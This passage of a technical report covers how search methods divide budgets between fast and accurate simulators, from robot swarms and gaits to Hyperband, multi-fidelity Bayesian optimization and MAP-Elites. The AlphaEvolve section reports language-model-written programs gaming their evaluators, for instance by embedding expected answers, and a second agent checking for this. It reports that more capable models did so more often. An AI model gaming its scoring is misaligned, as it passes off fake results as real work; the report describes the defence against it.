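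Chocolate assembles its controllers from 12 ready-made parts, described in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015). Six are behaviours: exploring, stopping, and moving towards or away from light or other robots. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, based on the colour of the floor, the number of robots nearby or chance. A design may use at most four behaviours, with at most four switches leading out of each. The search chooses the parts, connects them and tunes their settings. The simplest neural network in the comparison had 50 adjustable weights linking the sensors directly to the wheels, so it could produce many movements that Chocolate cannot.

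A press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles, where both teams worked, illustrates the danger of the extra freedom with robots that have to travel back and forth between two areas. A neural network may learn to drive in a circle that passes through both, which is very efficient in simulation. If one wheel is slightly larger than specified, the circle changes size and misses the areas. For a robot with wheels 5 cm apart on a circle of 50 cm radius, an outer wheel 1 percent too large shrinks the radius to about 45 cm. A Chocolate robot that steers by the light or the floor colour corrects its course as it moves.

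Mauro Birattari, who leads the research, accepts that a restricted method will do worse in simulation because it cannot use all the simulator's features. In the 2021 comparison this loss was small, because the neural networks scored about as well as Chocolate in simulation and sometimes better.

A better optimization algorithm still improves results within the restricted set. An earlier method, Vanilla, used the same 12 parts with a weaker algorithm. Francesca and colleagues compared it with researchers who programmed the swarm by hand. It beat those who could write any code but lost to those who had to use the 12 parts. Chocolate differs from Vanilla only in its stronger algorithm, and it beat both Vanilla and the researchers. With neural networks, by contrast, Hasselmann and colleagues got no relevant improvement from more advanced algorithms, even in simulation.

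The restriction removes every behaviour that the parts cannot express, whether or not it would work. The circular route is one of these, and in a swarm with closely matched wheels it would be a surprising but valid solution. The swarm can still surprise its designers, because the combined effect of 20 robots following simple rules is hard to predict.

### Learning where the simulator is right

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux leave both the simulator and the set of possible gaits alone. Their transferability approach uses a few physical tests to learn which gaits the simulator gets right, and the search then favours those. For the four-legged robot it worked like this:

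1. Simulate every gait in the population, and record the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the physical robot. Measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
3. Predict this error for the untested gaits from the tested ones, giving more weight to tested gaits with a similar distance, height and heading.
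4. Breed from gaits that offer a good compromise between simulated distance and predicted accuracy.
5. At the end, discard the gaits whose predicted accuracy is below a threshold set by the user, and choose the one with the greatest simulated distance from the rest.

A run of 200 generations used about ten physical tests, or 100 seconds of walking, alongside roughly 8,000 simulated evaluations.

The chosen gaits covered almost the same distance in reality as in simulation. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis put the difference at under 10 percent, compared with over 100 percent for the best gait from simulation alone. The chosen gaits also went further on the real robot than gaits from four other methods, each run at least ten times: evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests, searching only in simulation, improving the best simulated gait with ten small adjustments on the robot, and training a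 model on a few physical tests to predict distance. However, the approach did not find the very best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality.

Ten tests are enough because it's easier to judge whether a simulated gait is believable than to predict how far it will go. Predicting distance requires the mechanics of walking, which no program could work out from ten examples, but a simple threshold can reject many exploits, such as gaits in which the simulated body rises impossibly high or the legs move too fast.

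A gait with poor predicted accuracy can stay in the population and have descendants if its simulated distance is high enough. Testing the most unusual gait also makes the physical tests more varied. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that their group combined the approach with a quality-diversity algorithm and, with only a few short physical tests, evolved a collection of gaits that took a six-legged robot to any point within its reach.

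But the approach rewards agreement between simulation and reality, not performance in reality, so a gait that did much better on the floor than in the simulator would count as inaccurate. The approach would reject candidates like the best of Rosser's flapping wings, which produced far more lift than its simulation predicted.

### Simulators that report their own confidence

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like the simulator itself to return an estimate of how far to trust each score. Confidence would be low for fast, unstable movements, or for a gait that depends heavily on the exact friction of the floor. An algorithm could then favour candidates with both high scores and high confidence.

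The simulator could estimate the uncertainty in a candidate's score by running the candidate many times with slightly different settings, such as different levels of friction, and reporting the mean and the spread. A gait that averages 900 mm with a standard deviation of 400 mm would then look worse than one that averages 800 mm with a standard deviation of 50 mm. Running 20 versions takes 20 times the computation, although a graphics card with spare capacity can run many of them at once.

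The other suggestion is a shared online database in which users of the same simulator record what it predicted and what their robots did. This takes almost no extra computation, but it needs many users, and their results would be most useful for similar robots.

Spread alone is a poor guide because a simulator can be consistently wrong, as MJX and Genesis were in the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Varying the friction would make their predictions more spread out, but it would not expose an error in the contact equations. The database could expose such an error because it compares predictions with reality.

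A single reliability figure for a simulator isn't enough, since the most accurate of Gu and colleagues' driving networks did not produce the best policy. The search needs a reliability estimate for each candidate, in the region where that candidate operates.

### Checking with a second simulator

Researchers with no physical data can instead test solutions in a second simulator, where an exploit that depends on an error in the first will probably fail. In 2016, Eaton's *Bridging the Reality Gap* used this check for the Nao, a humanoid robot that can damage itself when it falls. Eaton evolved ball kicks in the V-REP simulator, with a score that rewarded the ball's distance and the time the robot stayed upright. Each search evaluated 120 kicks in each of 500 generations and took about a day on a laptop. Only successful kicks went on to Webots, a simulator with a different physics engine, and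 only kicks that also worked there were meant to reach the robot.

To test the filter, Eaton picked ten kicks that had done well in V-REP and ran all of them on the real robot, whatever Webots predicted.

| Result in the second simulator | Kicks | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable kicks, 1 failure |
| Fell once or wobbled badly | 3 | 1 effective but unsteady kick, 2 falls |
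| Unstable every time | 2 | 2 falls |

The filter raised the share of stable kicks from 4 in 10 to 4 in 5. Ten kicks from one run are a small sample, and some may have been closely related. Eaton also ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated one, which made success more likely.

Checking only the finalists in a second simulator takes little computing time. In earlier work by Boeing and Bräunl, every candidate ran in several physics engines and the search used the combined score. That exposes exploits before they can take over the population, but evaluating each candidate takes as long as running all the engines.

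Two simulators can still share an error. After Eaton's best kick, the real robot wobbled as it steadied itself, and he suspects that neither simulator had the right friction for the floor. The filter works best when the simulators use different methods, as with the independent scoring methods that exposed false hits in drug discovery.

### What happens to valid surprises

All these methods reject candidates from the regions where the simulator is poor, and some of those candidates would work. In a mild example from Eaton's test, one of the five kicks that did badly in Webots moved the ball effectively on the real robot. The loss could be worse in a search for new ideas, because designers' intuition may also be weakest about poorly modeled effects such as slipping.

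A search can't identify a surprising but valid solution in a region where its scores are almost meaningless. In the best-of-N model, extra candidates add almost nothing when the scores barely correlate with the true values. The four-legged robot's simulator gave high scores to a region of gaits that performed very poorly in reality. More simulated evaluations in that region would only have produced more gaits that nobody could rank. Finding a good one would have required physical tests or a more accurate simulator.

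The strength of this reply depends on how rare the surprises are. Suppose one in 100 high-scoring gaits from a poorly modeled region works, and ten physical tests are possible. The chance of finding at least one working gait is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, and the tests would probably be better used elsewhere. If one in ten works, the chance is about 65 percent, and rejecting the whole region is a mistake. Eaton's one in five is closer to the second case, although he was filtering finished kicks, not a whole region of the search.

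When a second simulator or a model of transferability rejects candidates, an engineer can look through them for anything unusual and re-score a few at higher fidelity. Minimal simulations and Chocolate produce no list of rejected candidates, because unusual candidates either score badly from the start or are never generated. With those two methods, a designer can recover a missed behaviour only by thinking of it and adding the missing interaction or module by hand.

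## Screening candidates cheaply and re-scoring the best

An engineer who wants a single best design has to divide the evaluation budget between a fast simulator and an accurate one, and each accurate evaluation reserved for re-scoring reduces the number of candidates the fast simulator can try. In the simplest plan, the fast simulator screens many candidates and the accurate one re-scores the best of them.

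### Splitting the budget in half

The best-of-N model shows how much this plan can gain. Take a budget of 100 accurate evaluations, a price ratio of 100 and a correlation of 0.6 between cheap scores and true values. With only the accurate simulator, the engineer gets the best of 100 candidates, worth 2.51 standard deviations above the average. With only the cheap one, the engineer can score 10,000 candidates, but the winner is worth 0.6 × 3.85 = 2.31. With half the budget on each, the calculation goes like this:

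1. The first half pays for 5,000 cheap evaluations. The engineer keeps the 50 highest scorers, which are the top 1 percent.
2. The cheap scores of those 50 average 2.67, so their true values average 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60.
3. Their true values still differ a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.82, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64 percent of the variation in true values unexplained.
4. The second half pays for an accurate evaluation of all 50. The best of 50 lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the group's average, which gives 1.60 + 0.82 × 2.25, or about 3.4.

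The split therefore does much better than either simulator alone. Scoring all 5,000 candidates accurately would give about 3.7 but would take 50 times the budget.

The exact split between screening and re-scoring matters little. Screening 8,000 candidates and re-scoring 20 also gives about 3.4, and screening 2,000 and re-scoring 80 gives about 3.3. The 34 percent that Flynn set aside for re-scoring genetic circuits falls within this range. The difference in compute between the two simulators matters more. If the accurate simulator takes 10 times as much compute as the rough one, instead of 100 times, the best split gives about 3.0. If it takes only twice as much, the best split gives about 2.55, which is hardly better than using the accurate simulator for everything.

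### When exploits fill the shortlist

That calculation leaves out exploits. Suppose that some candidates are exploits, that every exploit outscores every legitimate candidate in the fast simulator, and that the accurate simulator detects them all.

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, the 5,000 screened candidates contain about five. These take five of the 50 places on the shortlist, and the best of the remaining 45 is still worth about 3.4. If one in 100 is an exploit, about 50 exploits fill nearly the whole shortlist. Re-scoring shows that almost every finalist is worthless, but by then the budget is used up. Using the accurate simulator from the start would have given 2.5.

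A screen like this fails when the share of exploits among the candidates reaches the share that the screen keeps. As in the drug screens, a wider search with the same number of accurate evaluations keeps a smaller share of its candidates, so it fails at a lower share of exploits.

Lyu's team suggested spreading the tests over several ranges of rank, and that precaution works here too. The engineer could re-score 25 of the top 50 and another 25 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 500. If exploits fill the top 50, the second group still gives a design worth about 2.7. If there are no exploits, splitting the tests this way lowers the result only slightly, from about 3.4 to 3.3. Re-scoring in batches of ten also helps, because ten failures of the same type are a reason to fix the simulator before using the other 40 evaluations.

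An evolutionary search needs accurate scores before the shortlist stage, because by then it has long been breeding from candidates that exploit errors in the approximate model. Bhattacharya lists several ways to include accurate scores during the search. The search can use the accurate model only in some generations, for some candidates in every generation, or more often when the approximate model proves unreliable. Bhattacharya found no settled rule for how many candidates should get an accurate evaluation.

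### Successive halving and Hyperband

Many simulators have more than two levels of fidelity, so a search can screen in several rounds. The best-known methods for this come from machine learning, where the candidates are settings for a training program, such as how strongly it adjusts a neural network after each example. Fully training a network with each setting takes a long time, but a partly trained network gives a rough score.

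Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommended an existing algorithm, *successive halving*, for this problem. The algorithm divides the computing budget equally among the rounds. In each round it gives all remaining candidates the same amount of computing, ranks them and drops the worse half, until one is left. Each survivor therefore gets about twice as much computing as in the previous round.

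Jamieson and Talwalkar also worked out when it is safe to drop a candidate. If two settings would end with errors of 10 and 14 percent, their rough scores are certain to rank them correctly once each is less than 2 points, half the gap, from its final value. Similar candidates therefore need more computing to tell apart. The algorithm does not require an estimate of how quickly the rough scores settle, but its guarantee assumes that they eventually settle on the true value. Refining the grid in a fluid simulation can meet that condition if the equations are right. A simulator with the wrong friction cannot meet it however long it runs, so the last round has to use an accurate model.

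Successive halving requires the user to choose how many candidates to start with. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids that choice by running several schedules, which range from starting many candidates with little computing each to starting a few with much more. The table shows the paper's example, in which a full evaluation takes 81 units of computing and each round keeps the best third. An entry of 27 × 3 means 27 candidates with 3 units each.

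| Round | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C | Schedule D | Schedule E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 × 1 | 27 × 3 | 9 × 9 | 6 × 27 | 5 × 81 |
| 2 | 27 × 3 | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 2 × 81 | |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 | | |
| 4 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 | | | |
| 5 | 1 × 81 | | | | |
| Total units | 405 | 324 | 243 | 324 | 405 |

Schedule A tries 81 candidates with the same amount of computing that schedule E uses on five. Together, the schedules try 128 candidates and use 1,701 units, enough for 21 full evaluations. Running every schedule takes about five times as much computing as running only the best one, but the user rarely knows in advance which is best.

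When Li and colleagues ran this example on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, schedule B did best and Hyperband came close. On three harder image-recognition tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than fully evaluating random settings. The broadest schedule alone did better than Hyperband on two of the three, so the gain on those two came mostly from breadth.

Gradual screening also handles exploits better than a single severe cut does. An exploit that works only at the lowest-fidelity level survives the first round of schedule A but drops out in the second, and such exploits would have to make up a third of the candidates to fill the second round. The protection is weaker if several levels share the same error. An exploit that works at the three lowest-fidelity levels lasts until the fourth round, which has only three places, so three such exploits among the 81 candidates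 would be enough to fill it.

Hyperband draws its candidates at random, without using the results of earlier ones. *DEHB* (2021) gives this as the reason Hyperband can fall behind other methods in long runs, and combines Hyperband's schedules with an evolutionary algorithm.

Many evolutionary algorithms use only the ranking of the population, so Echevarrieta and colleagues' method looks for the simulator setting that takes the least computation while still ranking the current population properly, and readjusts it as the search goes on. The method judges rankings against the original simulator, so it can't correct that simulator's errors. They tested it on four very different problems, including turbine design, and in some cases the search reached the same quality in less than half the time.

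### Choosing each evaluation by its information

All these methods use a score that takes little compute to choose which candidates to evaluate further, and then rely on the more accurate score. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization* uses both kinds of score to predict the accurate scores of untested candidates.

The usual prediction method is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar candidates have similar scores. It gives each candidate a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near tested candidates and large far from them. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses these predictions to pick the next candidate to test, either because its predicted score is good or because its uncertainty is large. The multi-fidelity version also picks which simulator to test it with.

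Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, applied the idea to a cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving back and forth. They were looking for the best values of two numbers in the cart's controller. A physical trial took 30 seconds and a simulation about one second, so the price ratio was 30. Their method treats the real score as the simulated score plus an error, and models both parts as unknown smooth functions. Each step then goes like this:

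1. From all the results so far, work out how likely each pair of numbers is to be the best.
2. For each possible simulation and each possible physical trial, estimate how much the result would narrow down the location of the best pair.
3. Divide that gain in information by the time the test takes.
4. Run the test with the highest gain per second, and update the model.

As a made-up example, suppose a one-second simulation would provide 0.05 units of information and a 30-second physical trial 0.6 units. The simulation is the better choice at first because it provides 0.05 units per second, against 0.02 for the trial. But simulations can reduce uncertainty only about the simulated part of the score, so after a dozen of them, another might provide just 0.01 units. The physical trial is then the better choice.

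In one run, the method used several simulations to find the region where the pole falls over, and ran physical trials at steps 10 and 14. Across ten runs it averaged 2.7 physical trials and 11.9 simulations, compared with 3.5 physical trials without a simulator. This cut testing time from about 105 seconds to about 93, a saving of only about a tenth.

The larger benefit was that the method with the simulator found, in all ten runs, a controller that kept the pole up, while the method without it failed in four. Marco and colleagues report that the controllers found with the simulator were 33 percent better on average, but much of that difference probably comes from the four failures, which each received a fixed penalty score. The totals seem to leave out the initial experiments used to choose some of the model's settings.

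The simulator in this test was consistently too optimistic, and the model could correct for that because it estimates the error separately. One physical trial of an exploit would also lower the predictions for similar candidates, which neither successive halving nor a shortlist can do. This depends on the error changing smoothly between similar candidates. An exploit in a very narrow region could go undetected until the search happened to test it.

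### When a cheap level is worth including

A low-fidelity simulator isn't always worth including, even with a model that corrects for its errors. According to the review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), low-fidelity evaluations must provide enough information about the accurate score to justify the resources they use. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) tried to quantify this condition in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*.

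They measured how much of the budget the cheap level saved in reaching a set quality, compared with a search that used only accurate evaluations. A negative saving means that the search used more of the budget with the cheap level than without it. They described each cheap level by its cost relative to an accurate evaluation and by R², the squared correlation between cheap and accurate scores, which is the share of the variation in accurate scores that a straight-line fit to the cheap scores explains. The table gives the best result for each problem, except in the last row, which gives the results of two rules for choosing tests.

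| Problem | Cost of a cheap evaluation, as a share of an accurate one | R² | Share of the budget saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, a two-dimensional test function | 0.1 | over 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Branin, worse cheap level | 0.5 | under 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Porous materials that separate two gases | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule in water | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| How easily an electric field distorts a molecule | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
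| The same molecules, with an artificially worse cheap level | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 and −1 |

For the porous materials, an accurate simulation took 230 minutes and a low-fidelity one took 15. In the three chemistry problems with a good low-fidelity simulation, 60 to 80 percent of the evaluations were low-fidelity. A saving of −1 means that the search never reached the target.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend including a cheap level if it costs less than a tenth as much as an accurate evaluation and its R² is above 0.8. In this report's terms, that is a price ratio above 10 and a correlation above about 0.89. The correlation threshold is close to the 0.9 recommended in older engineering studies cited by van Rijn and colleagues. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues present their figures as a guide, not a guarantee. The savings in the table are for closing 90 percent of the gap to the best result of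 the accurate-only search. When they required closing the whole gap on the test functions, including the cheap level hurt the search.

The threshold for relative evaluation cost fits other evidence. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which an accurate evaluation used 50 units of budget and a rough one used between 1 and 25. The search got worse as the rough evaluation used more. The two-stage calculation also showed almost nothing to gain when an accurate evaluation used only twice the budget of a rough one.

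The correlation threshold of 0.89 looks too strict when the fast simulator is much faster than the accurate one. In the worked example, the correlation was only 0.6 (an R² of 0.36), but screening with the fast simulator still raised the result from 2.5 to 3.4. The fast simulator in that example was 100 times faster, whereas those in the chemistry problems were 6 to 15 times faster, with budgets of 30 to 50 accurate evaluations. An engineer whose fast simulator is 100 times faster has good reason to try screening at correlations well below 0.89, as long as some of the budget goes to re-scoring.

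A high correlation can also be misleading. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues estimated R² from 100 random candidates. A sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing no exploits if one candidate in 100 is an exploit, and a 90 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. The estimated R² can therefore be high even when all of the simulator's top scorers are exploits.

*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard Gaussian process with neural networks trained first on low-fidelity data and then corrected with high-fidelity data. The comparison covers 126 versions of a molecular search, which vary R² separately from the overlap between the ten best candidates at each level. The networks' advantage hardly changed with R² but grew steeply as the overlap shrank. Two low-fidelity levels with the same R² can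 therefore pose quite different problems for a search, depending on how well their best candidates match those at the high-fidelity level. This is why the top of the ranking needs its own check in addition to R². Every method compared used the low-fidelity level, so the results don't show when to leave it out.

### Testing the split on existing data

van Rijn and colleagues warn that the shape of the problem matters as well as the correlation, and offer a way to estimate a good split from evaluations already made. They take a set of candidates with cheap scores, some of which also have accurate scores, and repeatedly fit a model to smaller and smaller parts of it. Each time, they test the model on the accurate scores left out. The results show how fast the model's error falls with each extra accurate evaluation and with each extra cheap one.

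The value of an accurate evaluation relative to a cheap one can be expressed as an angle whose tangent is the number of cheap evaluations that improve the model as much as one accurate evaluation. For the standard test function Booth, the angle was about 88 degrees, so one accurate evaluation was worth about 29 cheap ones. Cheap evaluations are then the better choice only if an accurate one costs more than 29 times as much. For another test function, Currin, the angle was 34 degrees, and a single cheap evaluation improved the model more than an accurate one did. If an accurate evaluation costs 10 times as much as a cheap one, the next part of the budget should go to accurate evaluations on Booth and to cheap ones on Currin.

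The method needs no extra simulation, but it assumes that the error falls at a steady rate, which is only roughly true. It also measures how well the model predicts scores across all designs, while someone looking for the single best design mostly needs good predictions for the highest-scoring ones.

### Protection against a useless cheap level

An engineer can find out too late that a low-fidelity simulation is useless. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving a search a low-fidelity source unrelated to the problem. Each low-fidelity evaluation used a fifth as much of the budget as an accurate one. The standard multi-fidelity method kept running low-fidelity evaluations and never reached the quality of a search that used only accurate ones. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it wasted its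 budget learning that the two sources were unrelated.

Their remedy runs an imaginary accurate-only search alongside the real one. Before each step, the program notes which candidate the accurate-only search would test next. It follows the multi-fidelity suggestion only if two conditions hold:

- The combined model is already fairly sure of that candidate's accurate score, so skipping the accurate test loses little.
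- The suggested evaluation promises enough information for its cost.

Otherwise it runs the accurate test. This version stayed close to the accurate-only search when the source was useless, and it still benefited from the fast evaluations when the source was good. The user must choose the two thresholds, and very cautious ones lose most of the benefit of a good fast simulator.

This protection is not available if the accurate test is too expensive to use during the search. Chemists, for example, often run the whole search on computer models and make only the final few molecules in the laboratory. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically by dividing the accurate score into a part that the less accurate levels reflect and a part that they don't. Less accurate evaluations give no information about the second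 part, however many the search makes. If the second part changes which design is best, the search's final choice stays worse than the best design by a fixed amount, even if the search has the exact relationship between the levels.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using accurate results from earlier projects, since a laboratory that has tested similar molecules has some evidence of where its computer models go wrong. In their experiments, these results improved the search on both artificial problems and real ones from chemistry.

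### Staged tests for evolved programs

The same methods apply when the candidates are computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, searches for programs that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two parts, a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results.

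Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, count *evaluation cascades* among the features behind AlphaEvolve's success. In a cascade, each new program is run on quick tests first, and only programs that pass go on to slower ones, so a program that crashes or gives wrong answers on small inputs uses almost none of the budget. This works like successive halving, except that programs advance by reaching a pass mark instead of by ranking within a fixed top share.

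*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search for code that computes on encrypted data faster on Google's AI chips. The system compiles, scores and ranks each new program. Only the top-ranked programs that also give correct answers return to the database from which the language model draws its next starting points. Scoring on speed alone would be risky because a program can run faster by skipping part of the calculation.

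Programs can exploit an evaluator just as robots exploit a simulator, for instance by containing the expected answers. Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, checks for this. After each program is scored, a second AI agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or only exploits the scoring. Programs that fail cannot become parents. Like re-scoring, this evaluates a program a second time, but with a different method instead of a more accurate version of the first. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable language models wrote such exploits more often, so the check becomes more necessary as models improve.

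Ishibashi and colleagues also compared writing many programs with writing fewer programs more carefully, at an equal budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The search did better when the model wrote fewer programs and put more effort into each. This result concerns the effort of writing candidates, not scoring them. A computer can check almost instantly whether 26 circles overlap, so nearly all of the budget goes into writing the programs, and a faster evaluator would add hardly any breadth.

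## Dividing the budget when the aim is a varied set of solutions

Screening and re-scoring suit an engineer who wants one good design, but some users need a collection. A robot that has to keep walking after losing a leg needs a set of different gaits, and a designer at the start of a project may want to see which kinds of shape work at all. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) cites an interview study by the software company Autodesk, in which engineers and architects reported using optimization tools more often for early exploration than for refining a finished design.

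### A shortlist full of near-copies

An evolutionary search breeds from its best candidates, so its highest scorers are often close relatives that differ by a few small mutations. The faster, less accurate simulator makes about the same error on all of them, so once the accurate simulator has scored one, using it to score the others adds little information.

This weakens the two-stage plan even when the aim is a single design. In the earlier worked example, re-scoring the best 50 of 5,000 candidates raised the result from 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations above average because the candidates' errors were independent. If 90 percent of the variation in those errors were instead shared by all 50 finalists, only the remaining 10 percent would distinguish one finalist from another, and re-scoring would add 0.82 × √0.1 × 2.25, or about 0.6. The result would be 2.2, less than the 2.5 that the accurate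 simulator would have reached on its own.

The loss is larger if the aim is variety. The table gives invented figures for a search that has found five types of gait. For each type, it lists the highest score in low-fidelity simulation and the distance the same gait covers in accurate simulation. The search has also found dozens of bounding gaits that score above 1,200 mm.

| Type of gait | Best cheap score | Distance under accurate simulation |
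|---|---|---|
| Bounding | 1,300 mm | 400 mm |
| Trotting | 900 mm | 850 mm |
| Crawling | 700 mm | 680 mm |
| Shuffling | 600 mm | 750 mm |
| Hopping | 500 mm | 150 mm |

Suppose the budget allows five accurate evaluations. If the engineer re-scores the five best gaits overall, all five are bounding gaits, which perform poorly and cover roughly 400 mm each. If the engineer instead re-scores the best gait of each type, the same five evaluations reveal three gaits that cover more than 650 mm. One of these is the shuffle, which does better than the low-fidelity simulator predicted and whose simulated score was too low to place it among the five best overall.

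Re-scoring only the top gait of each type can miss good solutions. If the top bounding gait fails, the engineer never tests a quite different bounding gait that would have worked. Narrower types reduce this risk but require a larger number of accurate evaluations. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows had about 13,000 gaits in its grid after 40 million fast evaluations. If an accurate evaluation takes 100 times as much computing as a fast one, re-scoring every gait would take as much computing as 1.3 million fast evaluations, or about 3 percent of the search. If it takes 10,000 times as much, re-scoring every gait would take more than three times as much computing as the whole search.

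A grid also protects variety during the search. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for graphics processors and sorts them into cells by features such as memory use. A program competes only with others in its own cell, so one fast style cannot push out all the rest.

### How a grid fills up

If each evaluation landed in a cell chosen uniformly at random, n evaluations would fill about C × (1 − e^(−n/C)) of C cells. With 13,000 cells, 13,000 evaluations would fill 63 percent, and about 130,000 would fill practically all.

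Real searches take much longer. The six-legged robot's search filled one new cell for every 94 evaluations in the first million, and one for about every 8,300 in the next 19 million. A mutated copy usually behaves much like its parent, and some cells need gaits that few mutations produce. The later evaluations still had some use, because they also replaced mediocre gaits in cells already filled.

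The user chooses the size of the grid, and Chand and Howard (2020) point out in *Path Towards Multilevel Evolution of Robots* that this size determines the computing budget a search needs. A seventh feature with five levels would have raised the six-legged robot's grid from 15,625 cells to 78,125. Chand and Howard recommend removing features that are unnecessary or overlap with others.

More evaluations per cell also make it more likely that an exploit will displace a sound gait. When an exploit outscores a sound gait in the same cell, MAP-Elites discards the sound gait. Re-scoring can later expose the exploit, but the cell then has no other solution in it. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, that exploits always outscore sound gaits, and that candidates and exploits are spread evenly over 13,000 cells. After 1 million evaluations, each cell has received about 77 candidates,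 and exploits occupy 7 percent of the cells. After 40 million, they occupy 95 percent.

The real collection cannot have been that bad, since the physical robot usually found a good gait within a few tries. Exploits were probably rarer than one in 1,000, or clustered in a few cells. The example still gives a reason to store two or three candidates per cell, or to re-score occupants during the search instead of at the end.

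### What graphics processors have changed

Searches of this type used to run several dozen evaluations at a time on CPUs. *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (Lim, Grillotti and colleagues, 2022) moved all of MAP-Elites onto a GPU, together with a simulator that can run over 10,000 robots at once.

There was reason to expect larger batches to give a worse result, because with a fixed number of evaluations they allow fewer generations, and a gait can gain only one more change per generation. If one batch used up the whole budget, the algorithm would amount to random guessing with a single round of changes.

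Lim and colleagues tried batch sizes from 256 to 131,072 on simulated two-legged, four-legged and humanoid robots, with 5 million evaluations per run. The smallest batch ran for 19,532 generations and the largest for 39. They compared the final grids by the total score of all stored solutions, which rises when the search fills more cells or finds better solutions for them. Over ten runs per setting, they found no statistically significant difference between batch sizes. Larger batches tended to need more evaluations to reach that final level, so they might give a worse grid if the search stops early.

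One high-end graphics card completed 1 million evaluations of a four-legged robot in 69 seconds. An optimized C++ program took 1,243 seconds on 32 processor cores, and two Python programs took 6,509 and 7,234 seconds on the same number of cores. The programs used different physics simulators, so the hardware does not explain the whole difference.

Later work confirms that MAP-Elites tolerates large batches, but some newer variants do not. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2025), in *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations*, ran several algorithms on five walking tasks, with 1 million evaluations each. Varying the batch size changed plain MAP-Elites' final total by about 3 percent on average. Two variants that train a shared neural network to judge actions generally did worse with larger batches, because the network improves through many small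 sequential steps and larger batches leave fewer rounds for them.

Mitsides and colleagues' algorithm, ASCII-ME, has no shared network. It compares recordings of two trials step by step and adjusts a controller towards the actions that earned more. It finished in under 250 seconds on one card. On two of the tasks its total averaged 25 percent higher than the leading rival's, and it ran about five times faster. On every task it filled more of the grid than its rivals, with fewer evaluations, although its best gaits for a four-legged robot walking forwards were weaker. A better way of altering candidates can therefore add breadth without a faster simulator.

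The new speed allows either a broader search or a more accurate simulator. At the card's top rate of about 31,000 evaluations a second, 40 million evaluations would take 22 minutes. With a simulator 100 times slower, they would take a day and a half, still far less than the two weeks the six-legged robot's search took in 2014. This arithmetic assumes that trials are short and that the slower simulator runs equally well on a graphics card, though many simultaneous contacts often prevent this. Where these assumptions hold, the slow filling of the last cells is a reason to choose accuracy, since another tenfold increase in evaluations would add few new types of gait.

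### Repeating a test or trying something new

MAP-Elites normally evaluates each candidate once and keeps the higher scorer in each cell, so in a noisy simulator it collects lucky results. If the search tries 100 gaits that each stay upright in only one run out of 100, it has a 63 percent chance of recording at least one success, and that gait then holds its cell against steadier ones. Luck can also put a gait in the wrong cell. A grid of places the robot can reach may look full even though many of its gaits seldom reach the place recorded for them.

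Repeating each evaluation reduces the problem, but it uses up evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, compared ways of dividing a fixed 16,384 evaluations per generation:

- **Evaluate everything once.** The search tries 16,384 new candidates and has no protection against luck.
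- **Evaluate every new candidate 32 times.** Averaging makes the random error about 5.7 times smaller, but the search tries only 512 new candidates.
- **Re-evaluate only the stored solutions.** With 2,048 cells, one check of each leaves 14,336 evaluations for new candidates.

The last method concentrates the repeats on candidates in the grid. A lucky gait may enter the grid, but each generation tests it again, and its average score falls until a better gait replaces it. The method needs space for several candidates per cell, because otherwise an unlucky early result could permanently remove a good gait.

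To judge the finished grids, Flageat and colleagues evaluated every stored solution 512 more times. Testing each new solution 32 times failed badly with a simulated four-legged robot, and the search got stuck with a few solutions. Flageat and colleagues suggest that steady gaits are rare for this robot and surrounded by unsteady ones, so the search has to pass through gaits in which the robot often falls over. The 32 tests rejected these intermediate gaits, while re-checking the stored solutions kept enough of them for the search to progress.

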